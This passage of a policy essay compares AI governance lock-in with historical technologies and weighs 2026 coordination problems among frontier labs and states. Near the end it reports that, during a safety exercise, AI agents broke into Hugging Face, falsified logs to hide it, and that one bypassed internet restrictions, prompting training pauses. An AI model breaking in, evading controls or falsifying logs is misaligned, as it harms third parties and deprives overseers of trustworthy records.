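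If inattention protects policies, those that keep attracting interest should be less secure, and Freitas-Groff did find somewhat less persistence among policies likely to attract more interest after the vote. He also found signs of less persistence where politicians can negotiate over the details, as with taxes and laws in Congress, because a weaker version of a defeated proposal often passes later. AI rules are negotiable in this way and attract more attention every year, so an average from 800 state measures, most of which dropped out of the news, probably overstates how long AI rules will last.

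### Which decisions cannot wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask which problems people should work on now and which can wait. Their paper is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI systems take over much of the world's research and compress a century of technological progress into a few years. They respond to a sceptic who says people should work only on making superintelligent AI safe, because if it is safe, it can solve all the other problems.

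They accept that some problems can wait until AI can help. Extra effort today to search for new drugs by hand would matter only until AI could search much faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late in the process. But waiting is a mistake if the problem comes before AI can help with it. For example, a group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country, and would then control the more capable systems that others had hoped would restore the balance of power.

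Waiting is also a mistake if a problem will come late but the chance to act on it will disappear sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse give three ways this can happen.

Early decisions can become hard to reverse by setting precedents. Governments are now settling norms on autonomous weapons, which could affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had barely changed in nearly 60 years. However, a shallow agreement could easily last that long.

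Time lags also make early decisions hard to reverse. Treaties and institutions take years to create, and superintelligent advisers might not speed up the human negotiations much. Politicians and chief executives also usually stay in their jobs for years, so the people in charge at the decisive moment may have taken office well before it.

The third is what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing their own place in the society that will follow them. The United States and China could each promise today that if it builds superintelligence first, it will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. MacAskill and Moorhouse think each would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one country has built superintelligence first, it no longer has a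 reason to make that promise.

### Bargains that need uncertainty

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) develops this last idea. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Some bargains about the world after AGI work like insurance, in that people can only make them before they know how things will turn out. Many writers think nobody should make lasting decisions about that world until people have had time to reflect, but waiting that long could rule these bargains out.

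In the essay's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each. Suppose both value the logarithm of what they get, so that going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Each would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, and the agreement offers 50 times as much.

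Each side demands more as its chance of winning rises. If the United States has a probability *p* of winning, it values the gamble at 10^(4*p*) units. The table applies this formula to both countries.

| Chance that the United States wins | Least it would accept | Least China would accept | Would both accept an even split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | No |
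| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | No |

An even split is possible until one side's chance of winning passes about 92 per cent. After that, the two sides can still make a deal, but on increasingly unequal terms, until the winner is certain. The range of possible deals therefore narrows gradually here too, and two rivals need not panic when one first appears to be ahead.

The argument relies on both sides disliking risk. If each valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units and both would turn down 5,000.

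Enforcement is an even bigger difficulty. A country that has gained a decisive advantage can break its promise without fearing sanctions or a bad reputation. Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace, so that neither is ever strong enough to win by breaking the agreement, and each can punish small breaches. This works only if each can see the other's strength, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. But two countries that could maintain such a balance would already have solved much of the problem that made the bargain attractive.

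An early bargain might also be foolish. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* recommends requiring the parties to show that they understand the terms, capping how much of their future resources they can stake, and providing a way to cancel agreements that were clearly misconceived when they were made. These safeguards seem sensible for deals between individuals, which a court or another arbiter could oversee, but in a deal between great powers, the winner might use the right to cancel as an excuse to back out.

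### The case against early law

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues instead that the danger of lock-in is a reason for legislators to rarely write special laws for new technologies, because early laws are the most likely to be wrong and to stay wrong. In his account, people have greeted inventions from the printing press to ChatGPT with wonder, then fear, then legislation. He counts more than 150 federal bills on AI in a single two-year session of the US Congress.

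He gives several reasons for expecting such laws to turn out badly. Legislators lack the detailed, changing information they need, so they "must guess at the pace and path of innovation". Large companies can influence the rules, since each has a lot at stake while each member of the public has little. The rules then protect these companies from newer competitors and may fix early designs in place. Updating the rules is also slow. American agencies have to go through so many procedures to change a regulation that they often avoid trying, a problem lawyers call ossification.

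Dickinson would rely instead on existing general law, such as contract, fraud and compensation for injury, which courts can apply to new cases one at a time. For example, if a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, that person can sue for defamation without an AI statute.

This is a serious argument about rules that tell developers how to build their systems. Its weakness is that courts mostly act after somebody has suffered harm, which works for defamation but not for a disaster so large that nobody could pay the damages. General law also cannot reassure two governments that each is holding back. Other decisions can still become fixed if legislators do nothing, because the first companies to set a standard will shape what follows. Those may be the companies whose influence Dickinson fears.

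A law that expires unless legislators renew it might meet some of his concerns. In 1964 governments set up Intelsat, the first international satellite communications system, under interim agreements, which they replaced with permanent ones in the early 1970s. But if Freitas-Groff is right that inattention keeps policies in place, it would also end policies that have an expiry date. A useful safety law could lapse after ten years because nobody was interested enough to renew it.

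### AI rules since 2023

AI rules are only a few years old, but governments have already copied some of them and reversed or postponed others. One of the most widely copied is a threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Legislators like this threshold because developers can estimate their compute in advance and because it exempts almost all small companies.

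| Text | Threshold in operations | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶, and a training cost above $100 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | It took effect in January 2026 |
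| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10²⁶ | It takes effect in January 2027 |

The executive order introduced the threshold and required companies to tell the federal government about models above it. The order lasted less than 15 months, because one president can revoke another's orders with a signature. But eight months after the revocation, California enacted the same threshold, and New York followed.

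This looks like path dependence. By 2025 companies and legislators were familiar with the 10²⁶ threshold, and a state that chose another number would have had to defend it. But Liebowitz and Margolis's objection applies here too. Legislators may have kept the number because it was a reasonable way to single out the largest models, in which case an early accident did not lock them in. The gap between Europe and the United States also suggests that the pressure to agree on one number is weak. The EU settled on a threshold ten times lower only a few weeks after the American order, and the two still differ in 2026. A company can count its operations once and compare the total with both thresholds, so a second standard adds little work.

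A fixed compute threshold can also change in effect, covering more models over time while the models below it become more capable. MacAskill and Moorhouse's Forethought paper estimates that the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year, or tenfold in roughly 18 months. A threshold that only one or two models could exceed when legislators set it will soon cover many more. The paper also estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. After three years, a model trained just below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could therefore perform as well as one that would have needed about 27 times as many at the start.

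Company safety frameworks have moved from voluntary policy into law. A framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first prominent one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own. In 2025, the EU asked the largest developers for one in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. That year, California's SB 53 also made publishing a framework a legal duty for large developers.

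The legal requirement to have a framework fits Pierson's account better than the compute threshold does. The leading companies had already spent money writing their frameworks and had trained staff to use them, so complying with the requirement took less work than adopting an entirely new system would have. For the same reason, the requirement may have changed their behavior less. It has also proved more durable than the promises in the frameworks, since Anthropic has withdrawn its earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

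California's two bills resemble the pattern that Freitas-Groff found in Congress, where a weaker version often follows a defeat. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The veto of SB 1047 delayed a California law on frontier AI by a year, and the law that eventually passed left out much of what the first bill contained.

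The EU's AI Act shows that even a full statute can be changed before it takes effect. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. In July, days before the deadline, an amending law postponed them to December 2027. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. In Pierson's terms, much of the investment that might have made the rules hard to change had not yet happened. The delay benefited companies that had put off preparing and reduced the advantage of having prepared early.

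The order was vulnerable because a single official could revoke it, and the high-risk duties were vulnerable because they depended on standards that did not exist. Those reasons have little to do with the age of either policy. Three years is also too short to test Freitas-Groff's estimates, which begin to look striking only after decades. Over the next few years, it may be more useful to compare rules that have different procedures for changing them. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's compute threshold without a new statute, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. California's technology department must review the definitions in SB 53 every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to pass another law to change them. If inattention keeps old rules in place, California's compute threshold is likely to go out of date first.

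## When the rules for past technologies became fixed

Rules for AI are too new to show how long they will last, but rules for older technologies have had decades to settle or change. For six of these technologies, the table gives the date each first worked, the first rule or standard with large consequences, when the alternatives stopped being practical, and anything that later reopened the choice.

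| Technology | First shown to work | First consequential rule or standard | When alternatives stopped being practical | What reopened the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway gauge in Britain | 1825 | 1830: gauge of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway | 1846 for most new lines, 1892 for the last old ones | Nothing in Britain, but long-distance traffic did in North America and Australia |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1946: American law on atomic secrecy | 1946 to 1949, for international ownership | Fear of fallout and of more nuclear states, which led to treaties in 1963 and 1968 |
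| Power reactors in the United States | 1942 | 1957: first large civilian plant, with a naval design | About the mid-1960s | Nothing so far |
| Recombinant DNA | 1972 to 1973 | 1974 moratorium and 1976 guidelines | Never | Years of research without an accident |
| Medicines in the United States | Before 1900 | 1906: law against false labels | Never | A mass poisoning in 1937 and birth defects in 1961 and 1962 |
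| The internet | 1969 | 1974: publication of its basic protocols | By about 2002 | Nothing so far, though later software added protection |

Several of these dates are matters of judgement. For example, nobody can say exactly when one type of reactor became unbeatable, and medicine has no single invention that marks its start.

### Railway gauge

Gauge is the distance between the two rails of a track. When George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first designed only for steam locomotives, he set the rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. According to *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001), Stephenson gave no particular thought to the best width. He used the gauge of the coal lines near Newcastle where he had done his early experiments, and added half an inch. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Most railway engineers now think a somewhat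 wider gauge than Stephenson's is best for most purposes, though they do not think the difference matters greatly.

Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose 7 feet for the Great Western Railway, partly because he expected it to exchange little traffic with its neighbours. He was wrong, and where the gauges met, workers had to move everything from one train to another. Parliament investigated in 1845. The following year it required Stephenson's gauge on almost all new lines, with an exception for the Great Western, as Akerlof's *Railway 200* recounts. The Great Western began converting its lines in 1868. Network Rail's *Why the end of the gauge war didn't standardise Britain's railway* (2021) dates the last conversion to a weekend in May 1892. The law set the gauge for most new track 16 years after Stephenson's line opened, and converting the old track took another 46 years.

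Puffert tested how much early accidents matter with a computer model of 256 local railways, built in random order. Each railway was assigned a slight preference for a broad or a narrow gauge, but gained more by matching its neighbours and the wider network. In one run, 176 railways ended up with the broad gauge and 80 with the narrow. Puffert then shifted every railway's preference towards the narrow gauge by one ten-thousandth of the range of preferences. One railway switched to the narrow gauge, later railways around it did the same, and eventually all 256 used it.

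The model also explains why mixed gauges can persist when everyone would gain from a single standard. Converting costs a railway 10 units, and each extra railway in its network is worth 0.08. In the first run, a narrow-gauge railway that converted alone would exchange a network of 79 others for one of 176. If it had as many neighbours on one gauge as on the other, it would gain about 7.8, which is less than the cost. But if all 80 converted together, each would add 176 railways to its network, worth about 14, so the 80 railways are in an assurance game.

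Some American railways solved this problem. By the 1860s, North America had nine regions, each with its own standard gauge. The growth of long-distance trade, particularly in grain, made the differences expensive, and railways began to convert or pay others to lay a third rail. The last large region with a different gauge was the south-east, where the 14 main remaining companies agreed to convert together in 1886.

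Australia did much worse. In the early 1850s, New South Wales persuaded Victoria and South Australia to adopt a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches. New South Wales then hired a new chief engineer and switched to Stephenson's gauge after Victoria had ordered equipment. Puffert reports that removing the mismatch would have cost £15,000 to £20,000 in 1853, £2.4 million in 1897 and £12.1 million in 1913. Without adjusting for inflation, the cost doubled on average every six years or slightly longer.

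Yet the choice could still be changed. Between 1957 and 1982, the national government sponsored new lines that joined the state capitals on a single gauge. The cost of connecting the railways had grown, but so had the benefits, and a government with a bigger budget was willing to pay.

### A reactor designed for submarines

Naval needs shaped the civilian nuclear industry in a similar way. In 1942 Enrico Fermi produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. His reactor contained more than 430 tons of graphite, uranium and uranium oxide, and could not turn its heat into useful power. According to CSBA, a defence research centre in Washington, the naval officer Hyman Rickover then pushed for a nuclear submarine. In December 1947 he got the head of the Navy to sign a letter supporting one, although the project had no budget.

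Rickover's team developed a reactor that was compact enough for a submarine and used ordinary water, known as light water, under high pressure. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* explains that when the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, adapting a naval design was the fastest way to build one. The plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, and commercial firms developed the design further.

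The economist Robin Cowan (1990) uses this history in *Nuclear Power Reactors* to illustrate increasing returns. By the time rival designs were ready for the market, manufacturers had years of experience with light water reactors and utilities were familiar with them. Cowan reports that light water dominates the market even though it is considered inferior to other technologies. That judgement is hard to test because no rival has had as much funding or operating experience. Someone who shares Liebowitz and Margolis's doubts about QWERTY could reasonably ask for better evidence.

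The choice of light water also constrained some countries more than others. France switched from its gas-cooled design to light water in 1969, but Canada kept its own heavy-water reactors and Britain went on building gas-cooled ones into the 1980s. A government willing to pay for a separate industry could therefore sustain an alternative, at least for a while. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima led to stricter safety rules and persuaded some countries to close their reactors, but most reactors built since use light water.

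### The Morris worm and the early internet

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the internet to argue that governments should act early on AI. Governor Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047.

Engineers designed the internet's first protocols to connect a small community of users who trusted one another. Security was already a known problem. A 1976 article counted 339 computer-related crimes in 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. He apparently wanted to count the computers on the internet, but he could not stop the program, and within a day it had infected 5 to 10 per cent of those computers.

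A court sentenced Morris to probation, a fine and community service. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the punishment did nothing to make the network safer. The case shows a limit of relying on the courts, as Dickinson does, since a court can punish the person who exploits a weakness without making anybody repair it. The internet then passed from the American military to universities and businesses. By 2002, a study for two defence agencies had found that a great many companies, governments and users had a stake in the network. In Bommasani and colleagues' view, this had locked in its security flaws.

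They describe this as a missed opportunity, but the worm is weaker evidence for that than it seems. It spread mainly through faults in particular programs and weak passwords, which administrators could fix without redesigning the internet. Later software also added protection on top of the old protocols, such as the encryption that now secures most websites. The report's estimate of the damage is also unclear, because it puts the annual cost to the United States at "millions of dollars" but cites losses of 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

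An earlier government rule would not necessarily have made the internet safer either. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2024) describes how the American government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export for about two decades. The restrictions slowed the spread of encryption within the United States as well as abroad. If the government had redesigned the internet in the 1980s, it might have wanted a network that was easier to monitor.

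### The Baruch Plan and the treaties that followed

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the attempt to put the new weapon under international control. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider this in 1944. In March 1946, a group that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, wrote a detailed plan. The group doubted that inspections alone could prevent cheating, so it proposed that a United Nations agency own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the agreement broke down.

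Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal that June, made it tougher. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no Security Council veto to protect them. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until the final stage. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States had committed itself to anything.

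The Soviet counterproposal shifted the risk to the United States. It called for countries to destroy all atomic bombs within three months and punish their own violators, and it kept the veto. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, because several obstacles would each have been hard to overcome. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to attack Soviet facilities, a problem Coe and Vaynman also found in later arms control. Stalin was committed to building a bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep theirs as a defence against the much larger Soviet army, and expected their monopoly to last for years. Agreement might have required a very different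 world, perhaps one in which Stalin had died in 1945 or the two powers had less to fight over in Europe.

If so, 1946 was hardly a critical juncture as Capoccia and Kelemen define it, since the people in charge could not easily have chosen otherwise. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says the first Soviet test in 1949 effectively ended the chance of creating a central atomic authority, but Zaidi and Dafoe's account implies that there was little chance even before then.

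Smaller agreements became possible later. In 1946 Congress had banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy, but from 1953 the United States promoted peaceful nuclear technology abroad. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. In 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, a treaty banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Governments could detect most of the banned tests from a distance, and they left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The main commitment in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was that countries without nuclear weapons would not acquire them.

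These agreements were much easier to accept than Baruch's plan because none of them required the great powers to give up their bombs. They may still have achieved a good deal. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever had them. We can't credit the treaties with the whole difference, because some countries would have decided against building a bomb anyway.

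### Recombinant DNA and medicines

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer. In 1974 a committee of scientists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments, and by most accounts everyone complied. About 140 people, including lawyers, journalists, officials and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the research, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

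The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. (Vermeer dates the guidelines to 1975.) The feared accidents did not happen, and further research suggested that most of the experiments were less dangerous than scientists had thought. The agency began to relax its rules at the end of 1978 and relaxed them further in the early 1980s. The moratorium lasted about seven months and the strictest guidelines less than three years.

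The scientists' method outlasted their rules. After the invention of CRISPR, a precise gene-editing tool, researchers again called for a moratorium, this time on changes to human embryos that later generations would inherit. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped it. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, but scientists could not agree on a new global moratorium. Vermeer suggests that the earlier pause succeeded because it involved few researchers, who argued mainly about physical safety. The later debate involved more people, larger commercial interests and ethical disagreements that experiments could not settle.

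American medicine rules, by contrast, became stricter each time they changed. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and falsely labelled medicines, but nobody had to test a medicine before selling it. In 1937 a company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Officials could seize the product mainly because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The following year, Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug.

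Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around the world in the late 1950s and early 1960s. It never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used the 1938 law to demand more evidence. Congress still tightened the rules again in 1962, requiring manufacturers to show that a drug was effective as well as safe.

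In these two histories, early decisions did not always last, and whether a rule lasted depends on which part of it we consider. Regulators relaxed the DNA guidelines within a few years, and Congress rewrote its medicine law after 32 years and again 24 years later. But parts of each law persisted. American drug companies have had to submit evidence before selling a new drug since 1938, even though the agency later created faster routes to approval, partly under pressure from people with AIDS.

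### Do physical standards become fixed sooner than laws?

The standards for railway gauge, reactors and the internet all proved harder to replace than the rules on medicines and DNA. The reason may be more the number of people who have to agree than the materials involved. The materials do differ, since a railway has to replace track and rolling stock to change its gauge, while a legislature can amend a law with a vote.

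A comparison of railways suggests that both the number of decision-makers and the amount of track already built affected whether a network changed its gauge. The Netherlands and the German state of Baden both adopted broad gauges in the late 1830s or the 1840s, and both had converted by about the mid-1850s. Each had a single government in charge and a fairly small network. In Australia, several governments had to share the cost and argued about it for a century. Russia and Spain also had central governments but did not convert, because their networks were already large by the time they had much traffic with the rest of Europe.

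A legal rule can continue to affect technology after it is repealed, as export controls on encryption did. While the controls were in force, engineers wrote weaker "export-grade" encryption into technical standards so that companies could sell their products abroad. The government largely dropped the controls within a few years of a critical National Academies report in 1996. Vermeer notes that researchers were still finding security holes linked to export-grade encryption in 2023, in a radio standard used by emergency services around the world.

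### When disasters reopen a decision

When disasters drew attention to the medicine laws in 1937 and 1962, Congress already had proposals to work from. Supporters of a stronger drug law had introduced a bill in 1933, and Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959. The thalidomide disaster was about safety, yet the main change in 1962 was a requirement to prove that drugs work, which came from Kefauver's earlier campaign. The disaster drew public attention, but the content of the law had largely been prepared beforehand. This supports Dafoe's advice to build competence early.

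Disasters led to less change where no single body could act on them. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made international ownership of uranium thinkable, but the United States and the Soviet Union still had to agree to it. The Morris worm led the American defence research agency to fund an emergency response team within weeks. The team could help users after an attack, but it could not force manufacturers to sell safer software.

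Reformers cannot count on a disaster to improve the rules, because people may take the wrong lesson from it or ban something useful. Some disasters may also happen too late to prompt reform. After a poisoning killed more than 100 people, Congress could still govern and was able to strengthen the drug laws, but a catastrophe caused by advanced AI might leave nobody able to pass new laws.

### When few people hold the technology

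Early agreement should be easier when only a few people can use a technology, because they can talk to one another and notice if someone is missing. Recombinant DNA fits this idea. The researchers belonged to one profession, relied on the same funders and journals, and lost little by waiting a few months.

Nuclear weapons do not fit this pattern. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb and only the Soviet Union was close enough to matter, but they could not agree. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a fair bargain would have been easier to find if the two had been equally strong, because neither would have had to disarm or reveal its secrets first. But equality may also make an agreement harder to enforce. In Gan's model of an AI pause, evenly matched rivals have less time to respond to cheating.

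For much of the internet's early history, a few American agencies paid for most of the network and could make big changes to it. On 1 January 1983, the operators of the internet's main predecessor switched a few hundred computers from an older protocol to the one still used today. The agencies could probably have demanded better security too, but they cared more about making different networks work together. Having few decision-makers makes a coordinated choice possible, but doesn't ensure that they will want to make it.

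### What six famous cases can show

Like the story of QWERTY, each of the six histories is well known because something important came of it. Suppose engineers and governments made 100 early decisions about new technologies, and only ten had lasting effects. Historians would write mostly about those ten, so a reader who knew only those would think that early decisions nearly always matter. The referendums Freitas-Groff studied largely avoid this problem, since they include many that almost everyone has forgotten.

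Bommasani and colleagues chose moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. This lets them study each decision closely, but it also guarantees that every case contains a missed or useful opportunity. Vermeer chose technologies that influential people were already offering as models for AI. We can use such cases to judge whether a popular comparison is a good one, but not to estimate how often early rules succeed.

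Hindsight also makes it harder to judge when the rules became fixed. Because we know that Stephenson's gauge won, his visit to Liverpool looks decisive and Brunel's expectation of a self-contained railway looks foolish, but nobody in 1838 could have been sure of either. We may also wrongly date the end of an opportunity to the last dramatic event, as with the Soviet nuclear test of 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that their history is close to a single observation, because one large shock could have produced a different result. They recommend studying how officials formed their beliefs and made their choices, rather than treating the final outcome as the main evidence. Their sources on the Soviet side are also thin. The railways are better evidence because many countries and companies faced much the same choice, with different results. But gauge was mostly a matter of convenience and cost, and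 no railway company could use a wider track to destroy its rivals.

### How far the comparisons reach

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that none is a perfect model for governing AI. The best precedent depends on how AI turns out. If it is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, Vermeer thinks an international body like the one for nuclear energy might work. If it poses little danger, governments could leave much of the governance to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, shared norms like those in genetic engineering may be more useful than strict controls, which worked poorly for encryption.

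The study identifies several limits to these comparisons. Nuclear inspectors track uranium, bomb tests and missiles, whereas a finished AI model is a set of digital files that people can copy. Inspectors could monitor specialised chips, but this would fail if ordinary computers were enough to build a dangerous model. The early internet posed no obvious threat to human life. The biologists at Asilomar largely agreed on what the danger was, but Vermeer saw no such agreement among AI researchers in 2024. The study concludes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without such agreement, and notes that developers ignored a public call for a pause in 2023.

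Matching AI to a precedent in this way also assumes that we know why each precedent turned out as it did. Vermeer describes the four technologies by four main characteristics: whether they are dangerous, whether they have both military and civilian uses, how hard it is to enter the field, and whether anyone can control the physical equipment. Each technology has a different combination of these, so with only four cases, nobody can tell which characteristic decided the outcome, or whether something else did, such as the skill of the people involved.

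Zaidi and Dafoe add other differences between AI and the bomb. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology already has great economic value. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs bring it little advantage, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. The negotiators of 1946 had also just seen what an atomic bomb did to a city. AI is the easier case in one respect, because the great powers of 2021 had more in common and knew more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946.

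*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses historical cases to examine whether one international body should oversee AI or many should share the work. A single body has more influence and takes fewer resources to participate in. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Without a central authority, agreements can also contradict one another. For years the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with others that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and its members took almost three decades to agree on limits on the replacements.

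However, large bodies are slow to set up and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a cut of 38 per cent among 125 parties. AI could change a good deal in that time. A single body responsible for every issue can also fail on all of them, and companies that want to influence the rules need to lobby only that body. If it demands a lot of its members, the countries that lead in AI may refuse to join.

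Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a badly designed body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also show that an early agreement can influence later ones on other subjects. Negotiators carried the approach of setting targets and deadlines from an air pollution treaty to the Montreal Protocol and then to Kyoto, and countries still use it in their Paris Agreement pledges. The first serious international agreement on AI could similarly become a template, even if it covers only a small part of the problem.

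Cihon and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from trade and the environment, where governments had decades to repair a poor design. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and many smaller deals took almost half a century to develop into the World Trade Organization. The researchers also admit that the main obstacle may be conflict between powerful states, which redesigning institutions cannot remove. They recommended watching whether the existing bodies contradict one another, work together and fill the gaps before creating a central one. That advice is sensible if waiting does little harm, but it could be dangerous if the decisive period for AI lasts only a few years.

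## How hard the AI coordination problems of 2026 are

In 2026, three groups of rivals faced coordination problems over AI: the frontier companies, the legislatures that write rules for them, and the governments of the United States and China. The difficulty of each problem depends on who has to agree, what they would give up, and whether anyone can check that they have kept the agreement.

### What experts thought was at stake

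*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 AI experts on 24 risks. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states race to deploy AI for advantage and release unsafe systems as a result.

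The experts rated how much harm each risk would do over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Competitive dynamics averaged 3.49, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and a 7 per cent chance if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

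A catastrophe here could be a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so the 16.6 per cent estimate includes outcomes far less severe than human extinction. Experts rated only the risks in their own field, and people who study AI races may be unusually worried about them. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

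For competitive dynamics, the drop from 16.6 to 7 per cent cuts the odds of a catastrophe by about 62 per cent. The same efforts cut the odds by only about half for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues point out that risks with higher ratings have more room to fall, but competitive dynamics started lower and fell further in proportion. The experts were told to assume that companies and governments would make these efforts, so their answers help to show how much a solution would reduce the risk, but not how hard it would be to achieve.

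### Restraint among the frontier companies

For the American frontier to slow down, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would all have to agree. A developer that slows down alone loses time and customers to the others, while most of the benefit of its caution goes to the public.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company with a long lead can pause without falling behind, but the new rule doesn't require a pause when the race is close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. If every developer adopted this rule, at most one of them would pause. We can't tell from this change whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an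 assurance game, because a company that holds back alone loses out in both.

Some companies did stop work that summer. In July, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents took part during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Several pauses followed:

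| Announced or reported in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
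| September | OpenAI | The October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India reported the September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported the shelved release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

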